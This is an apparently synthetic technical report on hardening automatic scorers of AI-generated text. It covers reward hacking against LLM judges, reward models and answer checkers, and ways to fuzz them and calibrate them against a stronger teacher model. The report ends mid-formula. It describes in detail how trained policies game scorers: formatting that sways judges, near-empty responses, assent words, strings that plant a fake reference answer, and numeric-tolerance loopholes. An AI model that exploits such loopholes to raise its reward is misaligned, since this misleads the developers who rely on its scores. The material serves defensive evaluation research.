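# Hardening automatic scorers of generated text with adversarial fuzzing and calibration against a stronger teacher model

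## Automatic scorers, their loopholes and the two ways of hardening them

An automatic scorer is a program or model that gives AI-generated text a score or a pass/fail verdict. Developers use scorers to compare AI systems and to reward models during training. A scorer has a *loophole* if it gives high scores to some kind of text that does not deserve them, and a model trained with that scorer can learn to produce such text. This report covers two methods of closing loopholes. *Fuzzing* tests a scorer with many automatically generated or altered inputs to find ones it scores wrongly. *Teacher calibration* measures how much a scorer's judgments differ from those of a stronger model (or panel of models), called the *teacher*, and corrects or retrains the scorer to reduce the difference.

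### A judge swayed by formatting

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, April 2026) describes a loophole found by accident. Su trained four small language models with four different mixes of reward each, for a total of sixteen runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B earned reward only for answering factual questions from HotpotQA, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, again with GPT-4o as judge. The run's SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 training steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. None of the other fifteen runs showed a similar jump.

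The model had not learned the facts. At the end of training, Su took 150 SimpleQA questions and searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained either, and 85% of those marked correct contained neither. Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but the table in the same post shows it is a share of all responses. Su does not explain why this sample scored 31% when the training curve had reached 95%. When Su ran the judge five times on the same responses, at least 95% of them got the same grade every time, so chance does not explain the result.

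However, the format of the responses had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. To test whether layout alone could change the scores, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to responses from several runs, without changing the answers, and then grade them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Runs that had never found the loophole gained between 7 and 13 points. The run that had found it gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA, where its layout was presumably already close to the one the judge scored highest.

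*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) expresses the logic of such a test as a formula. If a rewrite $r$ preserves the facts and reasoning of a response $x$, an unbiased judge's expected score $s$ should not change: $E[s(r(x))] = E[s(x)]$. Su's version of the test may not meet this condition. Su reports no second search for the reference answers after the rewrite, and the gains grew to as much as 17 points when a stronger model did the rewriting. Better formatting could explain the larger gains, but the stronger model could also have corrected a few answers.

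*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides independent evidence that layout sways judges. Soumik gave five judge models pairs of responses with identical content, one in markdown (the notation that produces headers, bold type and bullets) and one in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 would be neutral. Four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored a mild 0.10. On a subset of 30 pairs, the other four preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers preferred it 57% of the time. Soumik's judges chose between two responses, whereas Su's compared a single response with a reference answer under a long set of instructions, so a judge that looks nearly neutral in one role may still have a loophole in another.

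### Kinds of scorer

Four kinds of scorer recur in this literature. A *rule-based checker* is ordinary code, such as an answer matcher, a format validator, or a set of unit tests that runs a generated program and checks what it returns. A *reward model* is a model trained on comparisons or ratings to output a numerical score for a response. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the samples to grade and a context that holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. It returns a score for one sample, a preference between two, or a ranking of more than two. A *rubric grader* is a judge that works through a list of weighted criteria and adds up the results.

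The context is part of the scorer, and a loophole can depend on it. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the behaviour since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the old prompt produced the behaviour in only one of sixteen runs.

Rule-based checkers need little compute and give repeatable results. There is little reason to use anything else when one fits the task, but often none does. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that is maintainable as well as code that passes its tests. Unit tests don't measure maintainability.

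A loophole distorts the rankings a scorer produces and rewards cheating when the scorer is used for training. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models could cheat the checker on 323 of them (16%), given only the task description.

### Loopholes and error rates

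Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, supplies the notation. For an output $c$, let $A(c) = 1$ if the scorer accepts it and 0 if not, and let $T(c) = 1$ if it is truly correct and 0 if not. The dangerous case is

$$A(c) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(c) = 0.$$

A bad output that the scorer accepts is a false positive. A loophole is a kind of input that produces false positives, and an *exploit is* a particular output that scores high through a loophole. The *false-positive rate* is the share of truly bad outputs that the scorer accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of truly good outputs that it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, so a scorer can do well on one and badly on the other.

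| Scorer and outputs | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, on Ray's test answers | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10/60 = 17% | 0/40 = 0% |
| GPT-4o judge, on Qwen3-4B before training | 1 | 137 | 7 | 5 | 1/138 = 0.7% | 5/12 = 42% |
| GPT-4o judge, on Qwen3-4B after training | 40 | 100 | 7 | 3 | 40/140 = 29% | 3/10 = 30% |

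The first row comes from Ray's test of math-verify, an open-source answer checker. All ten false positives are responses that mention the right value in their prose without presenting it as the final answer. Ray counts these as wrong under a stricter standard, though a more relaxed reader might accept them. Because $T$ always depends on someone's standard, a false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows whose standard was used.

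The other two rows are calculated from the percentages Su gives for 150 SimpleQA responses, counting a response as good if it contains the reference answer. That test is crude and the counts are small. But both rows use the same judge and questions, and only the model under test differs, yet the false-positive rate is about forty times higher in the second. A scorer's error rate therefore depends on the outputs it scores, and a rate measured before training may be a poor guide to the same scorer's error rate at the end of training.

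Rule-based scorers tend to reject correct answers, while model-based scorers tend to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of scorer errors. One of those studies found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%. Some judges accept a response that consists of a single colon. But there are exceptions for both kinds of scorer. Unit tests are rule-based and often accept wrong programs, because a small set of tests leaves much of a program unchecked, and one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a checker tests and who built it predict the direction of its errors better than whether it is rule-based or model-based.

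### Why training magnifies rare errors

A scorer that wrongly accepts one bad response in 200 adds at most half a point to a system's score in a one-off evaluation. Competing systems probably gain about as much, so the ranking hardly changes.

Training is different because the scores feed back into the outputs. The usual method is reinforcement learning, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one common version of it into four steps. The *policy*, which is the model in training, writes several responses to the same prompt. The scorer scores them. The training program compares each score $r_i$ with the others in the group,

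$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and then adjusts the policy so that responses with a positive $a_i$ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Then the cycle starts again with the adjusted policy. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection: whatever scores above the average spreads.

If all eight responses to a hard question are wrong but the scorer accepts one through a loophole, the mean score is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the exploit gets $a = +2.65$ and each of the others gets −0.38. If four of the other seven had been right, the exploit would have got only +0.77. Loopholes are therefore rewarded most strongly where the policy has few honest successes, as with a small model given factual questions that it mostly cannot answer. The result is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score through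 loopholes instead of doing the task better.

Whether the error spreads depends on its structure. If a scorer's mistakes are random, the policy has nothing to learn from them. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning then depends only on $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$, where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. As long as $J$ is above zero, their model predicts that noise slows the policy down without changing where it ends up. The formula misses the problem with the GPT-4o judge in the table because that judge's mistakes were far from random. Its $J$ is about 0.58 before training and 0.41 after, so by this measure it looks serviceable in both rows.

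Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested mistakes of this second kind. They trained models on sums with a perfect checker and then built errors into it. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Another version of the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy mostly kept doing the arithmetic and opened with "Certainly", and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", it began writing code-like text with a made-up result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In a further test, the checker accepted answers close to the true one. Halving the accepted range, so that it covered only one side of the true answer, lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the outcome worse.

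Not every rare error grows, though. In the same experiments, phrases that were rare at the start and appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a case where a leaky scorer did little harm. Small models trained on 250 programming tasks, either with the three or so original tests per task or with about a hundred extra ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, yet on fresh tasks the two groups finished 0.20 points apart, and the share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps. The wrong programs that passed the tests varied widely. All 55 in the largest group were different, so perhaps there was no general trick for the policy to learn. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short, so a stronger policy might still find one. But the result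 agrees with the main finding of Gupta and Joshi, that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find it and repeat it.

### What fuzzing supplies and what the teacher supplies

Hardening a scorer therefore requires finding its repeatable errors before a policy does, and knowing what the right scores would have been. Fuzzing looks for outputs whose score, $A(c)$ in Ray's notation, may be wrong, and the teacher estimates the right score, $T(c)$.

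Su's case shows why the teacher needs the fuzzer. A perfect teacher checking the GPT-4o judge on the untrained model's 150 responses would have found, by the counts in the table, one false positive and five good answers wrongly rejected. The obvious correction would have been to make the judge more lenient, which was the wrong change. Ordinary outputs contain few exploits, because no one has yet had a reason to produce them. If one output in a thousand is an exploit, a teacher that labels 500 at random has a 61% chance of seeing none. By contrast, Su's reformatting test, a simple form of fuzzing, moved the untrained model's score by 12 points. Because the test needed no trained policy, Su could have run it before the first training step, with about 300 calls to GPT-4o.

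The fuzzer depends on the teacher just as much, because when a response fails in plain prose and passes with headers, at least one verdict is wrong, but the test does not show which. This is a smaller problem for arithmetic, where Ray makes wrong answers by altering right ones in known ways, so each test case comes with its label. Essays and medical advice have no such labels, and people are too slow to read thousands of altered versions. A stronger model can judge them instead, but it adds cost and makes errors of its own, and a policy may learn to exploit those errors too.

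Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, which reviews how developers manage training runs. They use "calibration" for correcting a scorer's known, systematic biases and "robustness" for keeping its scores reliable as the policy produces new kinds of output. A scorer can agree closely with its teacher on past outputs and still fail on new ones. Testing for this requires *held-out exploits*, which developers keep out of the repair process and use only on the repaired scorer.

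The combination is older than the current language models. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out a programme for training agents with reward models learned from human feedback. They already had an example of what could go wrong. In an experiment with Atari video games, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned more and more reward from it while its actual game score collapsed. Among their remedies was to train agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, have the user review the failures they found, and add those failures to the reward model's training data. The searching agent does the fuzzer's work here, and the human user is the teacher. (They separated such gaming of the reward from *tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the scoring process itself, for instance by changing its code. Tampering calls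 for secure software more than for better scoring.)

Leike and colleagues worried that the search would require too much human feedback to be practical. Later versions use models to do more of the work. Zhang and colleagues' method, ARES, looks for cases where the policy and the reward model both fail, uses them to repair the reward model, and then trains the policy against the repaired version. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model as its own adversary and report that it can expose and fix its blind spots without large-scale relabelling.

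## How to fuzz a scorer: the procedure on rule-based checkers

Fuzzing began as a test of ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to 88 UNIX programs, and on each version of the system about a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung. They counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so they did not need to know the right output.

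A scorer doesn't crash or hang when it gives full marks to a wrong answer, so the tester needs another way to detect the error. The tester can do this with little effort by constructing outputs already known to be correct or incorrect, or by running a second checker on the same outputs and inspecting the cases where the two disagree. Rule-based checkers are the easiest scorers to test this way because the tester can find loopholes by reading their code. That isn't possible with reward models and LLM judges, so testing them requires additional search methods.

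### The procedure

Ray wrote fuzzers for three kinds of checker: those for arithmetic answers, tool calls (requests a model sends to other software) and short Python functions. The steps are the same for each.

1. Choose seed tasks with known answers.
2. Write a correct output for each task and mutate it. Some mutations make the output wrong in a known way and others change only its appearance, so every mutant has a label from the start.
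3. Run the scorer on every mutant.
4. Compare each verdict with the label, or with the verdict of a stricter checker.
5. Log each pair of verdicts together with the output, its label, the answer each checker extracted and any failure to parse.
6. Keep the wrong outputs that the scorer accepted, mutate them further and return to step 3.

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing answer checkers, gives a reason for logging the extracted answer. A checker that found no answer has a different fault from one that found the answer and compared it badly, and a bare score of 0 hides the difference. (Zhong and colleagues hand the whole cycle, repairs included, to AI agents working in a loop.)

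### One answer and its mutants

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic questions whose solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. A problem in its style might be, "A shop sells 17 mugs in the morning and 25 in the afternoon. How many does it sell in all?" A correct output is "The total is 42" with "#### 42" on the next line.

The table shows how four checkers judge this output and five mutants. The first checker takes the first number anywhere in the output, a bug Ray planted. The next two are the modes of a GSM8K checker in XTuner, an open-source toolkit for training language models. Its "flexible" mode takes the last number anywhere. Its "strict" mode, which XTuner uses for rewards, takes the last number after a marker. The verdicts for both modes follow from the published code. The fourth checker applies Ray's stricter rules. It requires a marker, rejects outputs whose marked answers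 differ, and compares answers as numbers. A slash stands for a line break.

| Output | Correct? | First number | Last number | Last marked number | Marked numbers must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 42 / #### 42 | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The total is 42 / #### 41 | no | **accepts** | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| #### 41 / Some people get 42 | no | rejects | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
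| #### 41 / #### 42 | no, by Ray's rules | rejects | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects |
| The total is 42 | no, by Ray's rules | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
| The total is 42 / #### 42. | yes | accepts | **rejects** | **rejects** | accepts |

Bold type marks the errors. The second and third rows both have the right number in the wrong place, but each fools a different checker, so a tester who tried only one would have approved a faulty checker.

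The contradictory answer in the fourth row is more debatable. NVIDIA's guide recommends taking the last marked answer, so that the checker doesn't score an answer from the intermediate reasoning, and a model that corrects its own mistake arguably deserves credit. A policy also gains little by listing several answers if only the last one counts. Ray's rules are stricter. Either choice is defensible, but the tester has to make it before fuzzing because it determines the label.

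The last row shows a bug in XTuner. Its pattern matches digits, commas and full stops, so it extracts "42." with the full stop and compares it as text with "42". A policy in training would probably learn to leave the full stop out. But in a ranking of finished systems, one that ends its answers with full stops would lose marks for correct arithmetic.

### Labels known by construction

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) labelled cases this way by applying 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 from public mathematics datasets and the rest synthetic. If a transformation preserves the meaning, such as turning a fraction into a decimal, a checker that rejects the result has made a false negative. If it changes the meaning, such as adding one to the answer, a checker that accepts the result has made a false positive. Nobody has to judge the cases by hand, so the test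 can be as large as the tester likes. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts without a GPU.

The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites, counting only the formats within each checker's scope. Two were configurations of the same library, math-verify, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the library's default configuration, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation. For example, it accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop, much as XTuner's checker does with 42.

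The rewrites that add one to the answer exposed a loophole that depends on the seed. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the true answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from there up, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by only 0.01%. A tester whose seeds all resembled 17 + 25 would have recorded no errors. In Xin's sample, the checker accepted 206 of the 1,287 off-by-one answers, a false-positive rate of 16%, but larger seeds could have raised the rate to 100%. The sample code in NVIDIA's guide allows a difference of one part in a million, so it has the same loophole from about one million up, though the guide tells readers to set the tolerance to suit the task.

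Testers still have blind spots when the labels are known. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) applies the method to two benchmarks in which AI agents operate software, starting from a correct run and editing it. Planted omissions and wrong values produced no confirmed false positives, but unwanted changes elsewhere in the system got past the checkers. The researchers wrote every edit after reading the checkers' code, and they acknowledge that this difference partly reflects where they looked.

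Harmless variations are also hard to anticipate fully. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of a scientific computing checker on 1,200 cases. The checker wrongly rejected six answers, all of them correct surfaces described by a different mesh from the reference's.

### Differential testing

For a long program or a complicated repair, it can be hard to predict what a mutation does. The alternative is *differential testing*, which McKeeman (1998) developed for compilers in *Differential Testing for Software*. McKeeman called evaluating the result "the ugliest problem in testing", and avoided it by feeding the same machine-generated C programs to several compilers. If the compiler under test crashed, looped or gave a different result from the others, the system saved the case for a person to examine. It discarded all other cases.

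With scorers, the second program is usually a stricter and slower checker. Ray calls an output an exploit candidate if the tested checker accepts it and the strict one rejects it. The candidate may not be a real exploit, because the strict checker may be wrong, or the two may differ without either being wrong, as two C compilers can when the C standard leaves a choice to the compiler.

Zhang measured how often this happens in the experiment with leaky programming tests. In the main set of training runs, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the longer tests. Zhang audited all of them and could confirm a real bug in only 47.57%, so counting every disagreement as a false positive would have roughly doubled the total. Differential testing also misses any wrong program that both checkers accept, because there is no disagreement to audit.

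Still, disagreements found before training predicted problems during training well. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the longer ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to be those where the original tests later rewarded more false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Because the audit used ordinary outputs without mutation, it could only find errors the model was already making.

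### Ray's experiment with planted bugs

Ray tested the full loop on checkers with known faults, each paired with a strict counterpart. The buggy arithmetic checker took the first number it found. The buggy tool-call checker looked for the required fields in a request but ignored their contents. The buggy code checker ran only the tests visible to the programmer and accepted programs that just printed the expected result. Ray ran the fuzzers ten times with different random seeds. Each run drew 200 arithmetic outputs, 120 of them wrong. It also drew 500 tool calls and 100 programs, all of them wrong.

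The buggy checkers had average false-positive rates of 0.83 for arithmetic, 0.87 for tool calls and 0.56 for code. The strict checkers had no false positives. Ray then repaired the buggy checkers one step at a time and counted the wrong outputs that still passed.

| Checker | Wrong outputs tested | Still accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 100 at the start; final-answer marker, 28; no contradictions, 28; tight numeric tolerance, 0 |
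| Tool calls | 500 | 437 at the start; tool name, 374; argument values, 187; no extra fields, 124; no duplicate fields, 62; nothing but the request itself, 0 |
| Code | 100 | 55 at the start; returned value instead of printed text, 26; hidden tests, 0; function name, 0; time limit, 0 |

Ray considers the check on argument values the most useful repair for tool calls because it removed 187 errors at once. But these counts depend heavily on how Ray built the test set. If the 500 mutants were split evenly among the eight kinds of mutation Ray lists for tool calls, there would be about 62.5 of each. Every drop in the error count is close to a multiple of that number, so the argument check probably stopped three kinds of mutant and each of the other checks stopped one. If so, a false-positive rate of 0.87 means that seven of the eight kinds fooled the checker, and it does not estimate how often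 a model in training would fool it.

The order of the repairs also affects how much each one appears to contribute. The check for contradictions removed nothing, perhaps only because the marker requirement had already caught the outputs that this check would have stopped. To measure each check's contribution, a developer would have to add the checks in several orders or remove them one by one from the finished checker.

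In a separate test of step 6, Ray reworded the mutants and ran them again. Exploit candidates made up 51% of the arithmetic outputs, 89% of the tool calls and 53% of the programs. Ray mutated those candidates once more, and the share rose to 100% in all three families. Some rise was inevitable, because Ray carried only successful exploits into the second round. But all of them still worked after their surface changed, which is more informative because a policy can reuse an exploit across tasks only if it survives such changes.

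Ray also measured how many attempts it takes to find an exploit when the searcher sees only the reward. The search drew on a fixed pool of output templates. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials against the buggy arithmetic checker and in 98 of 100 for tool calls, and it never needed more than four queries for either. If the search draws templates at random, a pool in which about three quarters of the templates are exploits would produce the 94% rate, since $1 - 0.25^2 \approx 0.94$. A language model's ordinary outputs would contain far fewer exploits, so the search would take longer.

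Two simple optimizers then stood in for training. One sampled templates, kept those that scored well and mutated them. The other kept a numerical preference for each template and raised it when the template earned reward, which is a minimal form of reinforcement learning. Against the buggy arithmetic checker, the first optimizer ended with an average reward of 0.97, while the strict checker accepted only 15% of its outputs. On tool calls it reached a reward of 1.00, again with 15% correct. The second optimizer's results were within a few points of these.

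When the strict checker supplied the reward, the gap between reward and correctness was necessarily zero, because the same checker measured both. The share of correct outputs is a better comparison. It was 76% to 92% under the strict checkers and 15% to 18% under the buggy ones. The optimizers could find correct answers in both cases, but the buggy checkers rewarded exploits just as highly, so the reward did not favor correct answers.

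### Why a low error rate can mislead

Planted bugs show that the method can find bugs, but not whether real checkers have any. Ray therefore ran some of the mutants through three open-source programs: math-verify; a final-answer checker built on the algebra library SymPy; and jsonschema, which checks whether structured data has the required form. Ray reports false positives, acceptance (the share of all outputs accepted) and coverage (the share that the program could parse). Readers can use these three measures to work out what happened to each group of outputs.

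| Checker | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, parsed and rejected | Wrong, not parsed | Correct, accepted | Acceptance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 of 40 | 50% | 90% |
| SymPy checker | 0 | 36 | 24 | 40 of 40 | 40% | 76% |
| jsonschema | 0 | 0 | 80 | none tested | 0% | 0% |

The false-positive rate for jsonschema was zero because it could not parse any of the 80 strings, so the test never reached the part of the program that compares a request with the rules. McKeeman had the same difficulty with compilers. Random characters rarely got past the first stage, and McKeeman eventually built test programs at seven levels of quality, from random characters to valid programs that resembled real ones.

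An unparsed output earns no reward, but it also leaves the checker's comparison untested. This matters because a policy in training soon learns to write output that parses, and its reward then depends on that comparison. Xin therefore writes "not applicable" instead of 0% where a checker returned no verdicts. A simple safeguard is to include honest outputs in every test. *envfuzz* (hinanohart, 2026), a small open-source fuzzer for training tasks, runs a correct answer, an honest wrong answer and an empty one alongside its attacks. A checker that rejects everything fails on the correct answer.

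Ray treats the SymPy checker's lower acceptance as a drawback of its strictness. On these outputs, however, both programs accepted all 40 correct answers, and the ten additional answers that math-verify accepted were all false positives. The SymPy checker might well reject some correct answers if they were more varied. According to the *Math-Verify* documentation, the program looks for an answer in any format because stricter programs had underestimated some models by as much as 40 points. It tries the most specific answer patterns first and falls back on looser ones, which is presumably how it came to accept a number mentioned in passing.

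The strict checkers' zeros in the planted-bug experiment deserve some suspicion too. Ray wrote the bugs, the mutations that trigger them and the checkers that catch them, so any kind of error that Ray did not think of is missing from all three. Ray acknowledges this, describing the strict checker as a working stand-in for the truth. Repeating the runs does not reveal the missing errors. The confidence interval for the buggy arithmetic checker is narrow, from 0.824 to 0.841, but it measures the variation between samples from one pool of mutants, and it would be just as narrow if the pool lacked the most important kind of mutant. The workloads are also small. A further test with programs in the style of HumanEval, a well-known set of coding problems, used 20 programs for four tasks. The buggy checker accepted all 16 incorrect programs, and the strict checker accepted none of them.

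One partial remedy is to check whether the test suite catches deliberately weakened copies of the checker. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes copies with a required check removed or a condition replaced by automatic acceptance. The suites for all 222 tasks in the benchmark caught every weakened copy, across 1,410 configurations, but tasks were kept only if their suites did so. The method shows whether a set of mutants covers the checks a program already has, but it can't reveal missing checks.

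Another remedy is to attack checkers that somebody else wrote. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked the unit tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs for AI systems to fix. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automatic attacker got a known-wrong fix past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks at the first attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. The difference is a fair measure of what step 6 adds. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark had tests that rejected correct fixes. A fuzzer that looks only for false positives would therefore miss many of the tests' faults.

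Developers of large models now test this way before training, and they still find loopholes afterwards. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) had AI agents try to cheat its training tasks in advance, but it also audits the model's work throughout training because a changing policy may discover shortcuts that the agents missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes audits before training, and it merged another 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks during the run.

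## Finding loopholes in reward models and LLM judges

Reward models and LLM judges compute their verdicts from billions of numerical weights rather than from code that a tester can read for loopholes. Reading the weights does not show which inputs the scorer overrates. Testing every input is also impossible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) allows $10^{35}$ different strings of seven tokens, and most responses are far longer. The tester therefore needs to search for inputs that are likely to fool the scorer, preferably ones that a policy might write.

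### Why published exploits are not enough

The easiest test is to reuse published exploits. One well-known group is nearly empty responses, such as a single punctuation mark or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. Al Masoud and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 80% to 90% for such responses, on judges that included GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Llama-3-70B, which date from 2024 and 2025.

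Newer judges are much better at rejecting the same exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven open judges on 471 mathematics problems, using one string from each of 14 classes of exploit. An older verifier with 1.5 billion parameters accepted two of the strings on more than 60% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted one string on 1.5% of the problems, another on 0.4% and the other twelve on none.

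This is reassuring about those strings but not necessarily about the classes they represent, because a judge's false-positive rate for a single string could differ from its class average by up to 67 percentage points. A list of published exploits is therefore useful mainly for checking that old loopholes stay closed.

### Searching a judge's likely continuations

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, a paper accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, look for new exploits automatically. Their judges see a question, a response and a reference answer, and reply Yes if the response is correct and No if it is not. Before it replies, the judge model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The verdict depends on the difference between two of them:

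$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}.$$

The judge outputs No when $F$ is positive and Yes when it is negative. The odds of No against Yes are $e^F$, so $F = 2$ makes No about seven times as likely as Yes, and $F = -2$ does the reverse. An exploit makes $F$ negative for a response that deserves a No. The search for exploits has four steps.

1. Take 50 questions from a dataset. Give the judge model each question and a short cue that introduces a solution, but not the grading instructions.
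2. Collect the continuations that the model considers most probable. Keep the 300 likeliest first tokens, extend them all by one token, keep the 200 likeliest pairs, and continue in this way down to the five likeliest strings of seven tokens. This procedure, a *beam search*, yields 690 candidates per question.
3. Insert each candidate into the full grading prompt as the response, compute $F$, and keep the candidates that make it negative.
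4. Rank the survivors by the number of questions on which they flip the verdict. Break ties by the average $F$, with the most negative first.

The whole search takes 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 GPU for each pair of judge and dataset. It needs the judge's logits, so it suits open-weight models.

Steps 1 and 2 don't use $F$. They assume that a policy, being a language model itself, might well write text that another language model assigns high probability. Li and colleagues support this with *perplexity*, the inverse of the average probability per token. Their strings have perplexities between 1 and 100, while strings from an older attack, which picks tokens by following the gradient of the judge's output, have perplexities between $10^6$ and $10^8$. A three-token string with a perplexity of $10^6$ has a probability of $10^{-18}$, so no policy will ever produce it by chance. At a perplexity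 of 10 the probability is one in a thousand, and a policy could easily produce the string. At 100 it is one in a million, and a training run like those of Lyu and colleagues samples only 76,800 responses, so it might not produce such a string.

Li and colleagues attacked six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four datasets. They counted only questions on which the judge had correctly rejected a wrong response. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs, their attack strings produced false positives on more than 90% of those questions. Ten strings that earlier researchers had picked by hand had average false positive rates of 54% to 72% on three of the datasets and 96.5% on the fourth, GSM8K.

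The comparison favours the search, because a question counts as soon as any string in the set works, and the search's set is much larger. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH dataset, the search produced 936 strings, which together fooled the judge on 99.85% of the questions. The top-ranked string alone fooled it on 32.7%. The top ten reached 61.5%, compared with 68.0% for the ten hand-picked strings, partly because the ranking favours strings that all work on the same questions. But the search also automatically found many more strings, which worked on nearly all the remaining questions.

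### Replacing an answer and adding to one

In all these tests, the string replaced the entire response. Li and colleagues also tested responses that stated a wrong answer followed by the string. The judges accepted these much less often. Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge built on Llama 3, accepted 58.1%, Llama-3.2-3B accepted 27.5%, and the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges accepted 3.5% to 23%. Without any added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers.

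The replacement test measures whether the judge rejects a response that contains no answer, which matters if a policy stops trying to solve the problems. The addition test measures whether a policy that still attempts them could get wrong answers accepted by ending them in a certain way. Neither rate estimates how often exploits will occur in training, and both count a success if any one of several hundred strings works. In Li and colleagues' own training runs, most of the exploits were empty responses, so the replacement test is less artificial than it may look. The wrong solutions in the addition test are not very realistic. Each is a single sentence containing the answer to some other question, and a judge might treat a page of plausible working differently.

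To find out what kind of text caused the false positives, Li and colleagues took strings found on other model families and discarded any that contained a chat-formatting marker, a speaker label, a heading that announces an answer, or a verdict word. Omni-Judge's false-positive rate in the replacement test fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so cleaning its input would prevent most of these errors. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday word of assent caused false positives in Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and no filter can remove ordinary words without damaging honest responses.

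Two of their checks show that such a search can easily overstate or understate a judge's vulnerability. When they ran it directly on Omni-Judge, it returned 526 apparent exploits, but 491 contained the reference answer to one of the test questions, and the judge was right to accept them there. The other 35 each worked on only one question. Strings found on other models fooled a judge called general-verifier less than 4% of the time, but ten strings of another kind, which imitate the layout of the grading prompt to plant a false reference answer, raised that rate to 32% on MATH.

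### Training a policy to attack a reward model

Strings of seven tokens cannot reveal what a reward model overlooks in a long essay. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore train a language model to write complete responses that the target overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, has to distinguish responses that score high because they are good from those that score high by mistake. For this it uses a second reward model. If $R_1$ is the target's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R_2$ is the second model's score, the attacking policy earns

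$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

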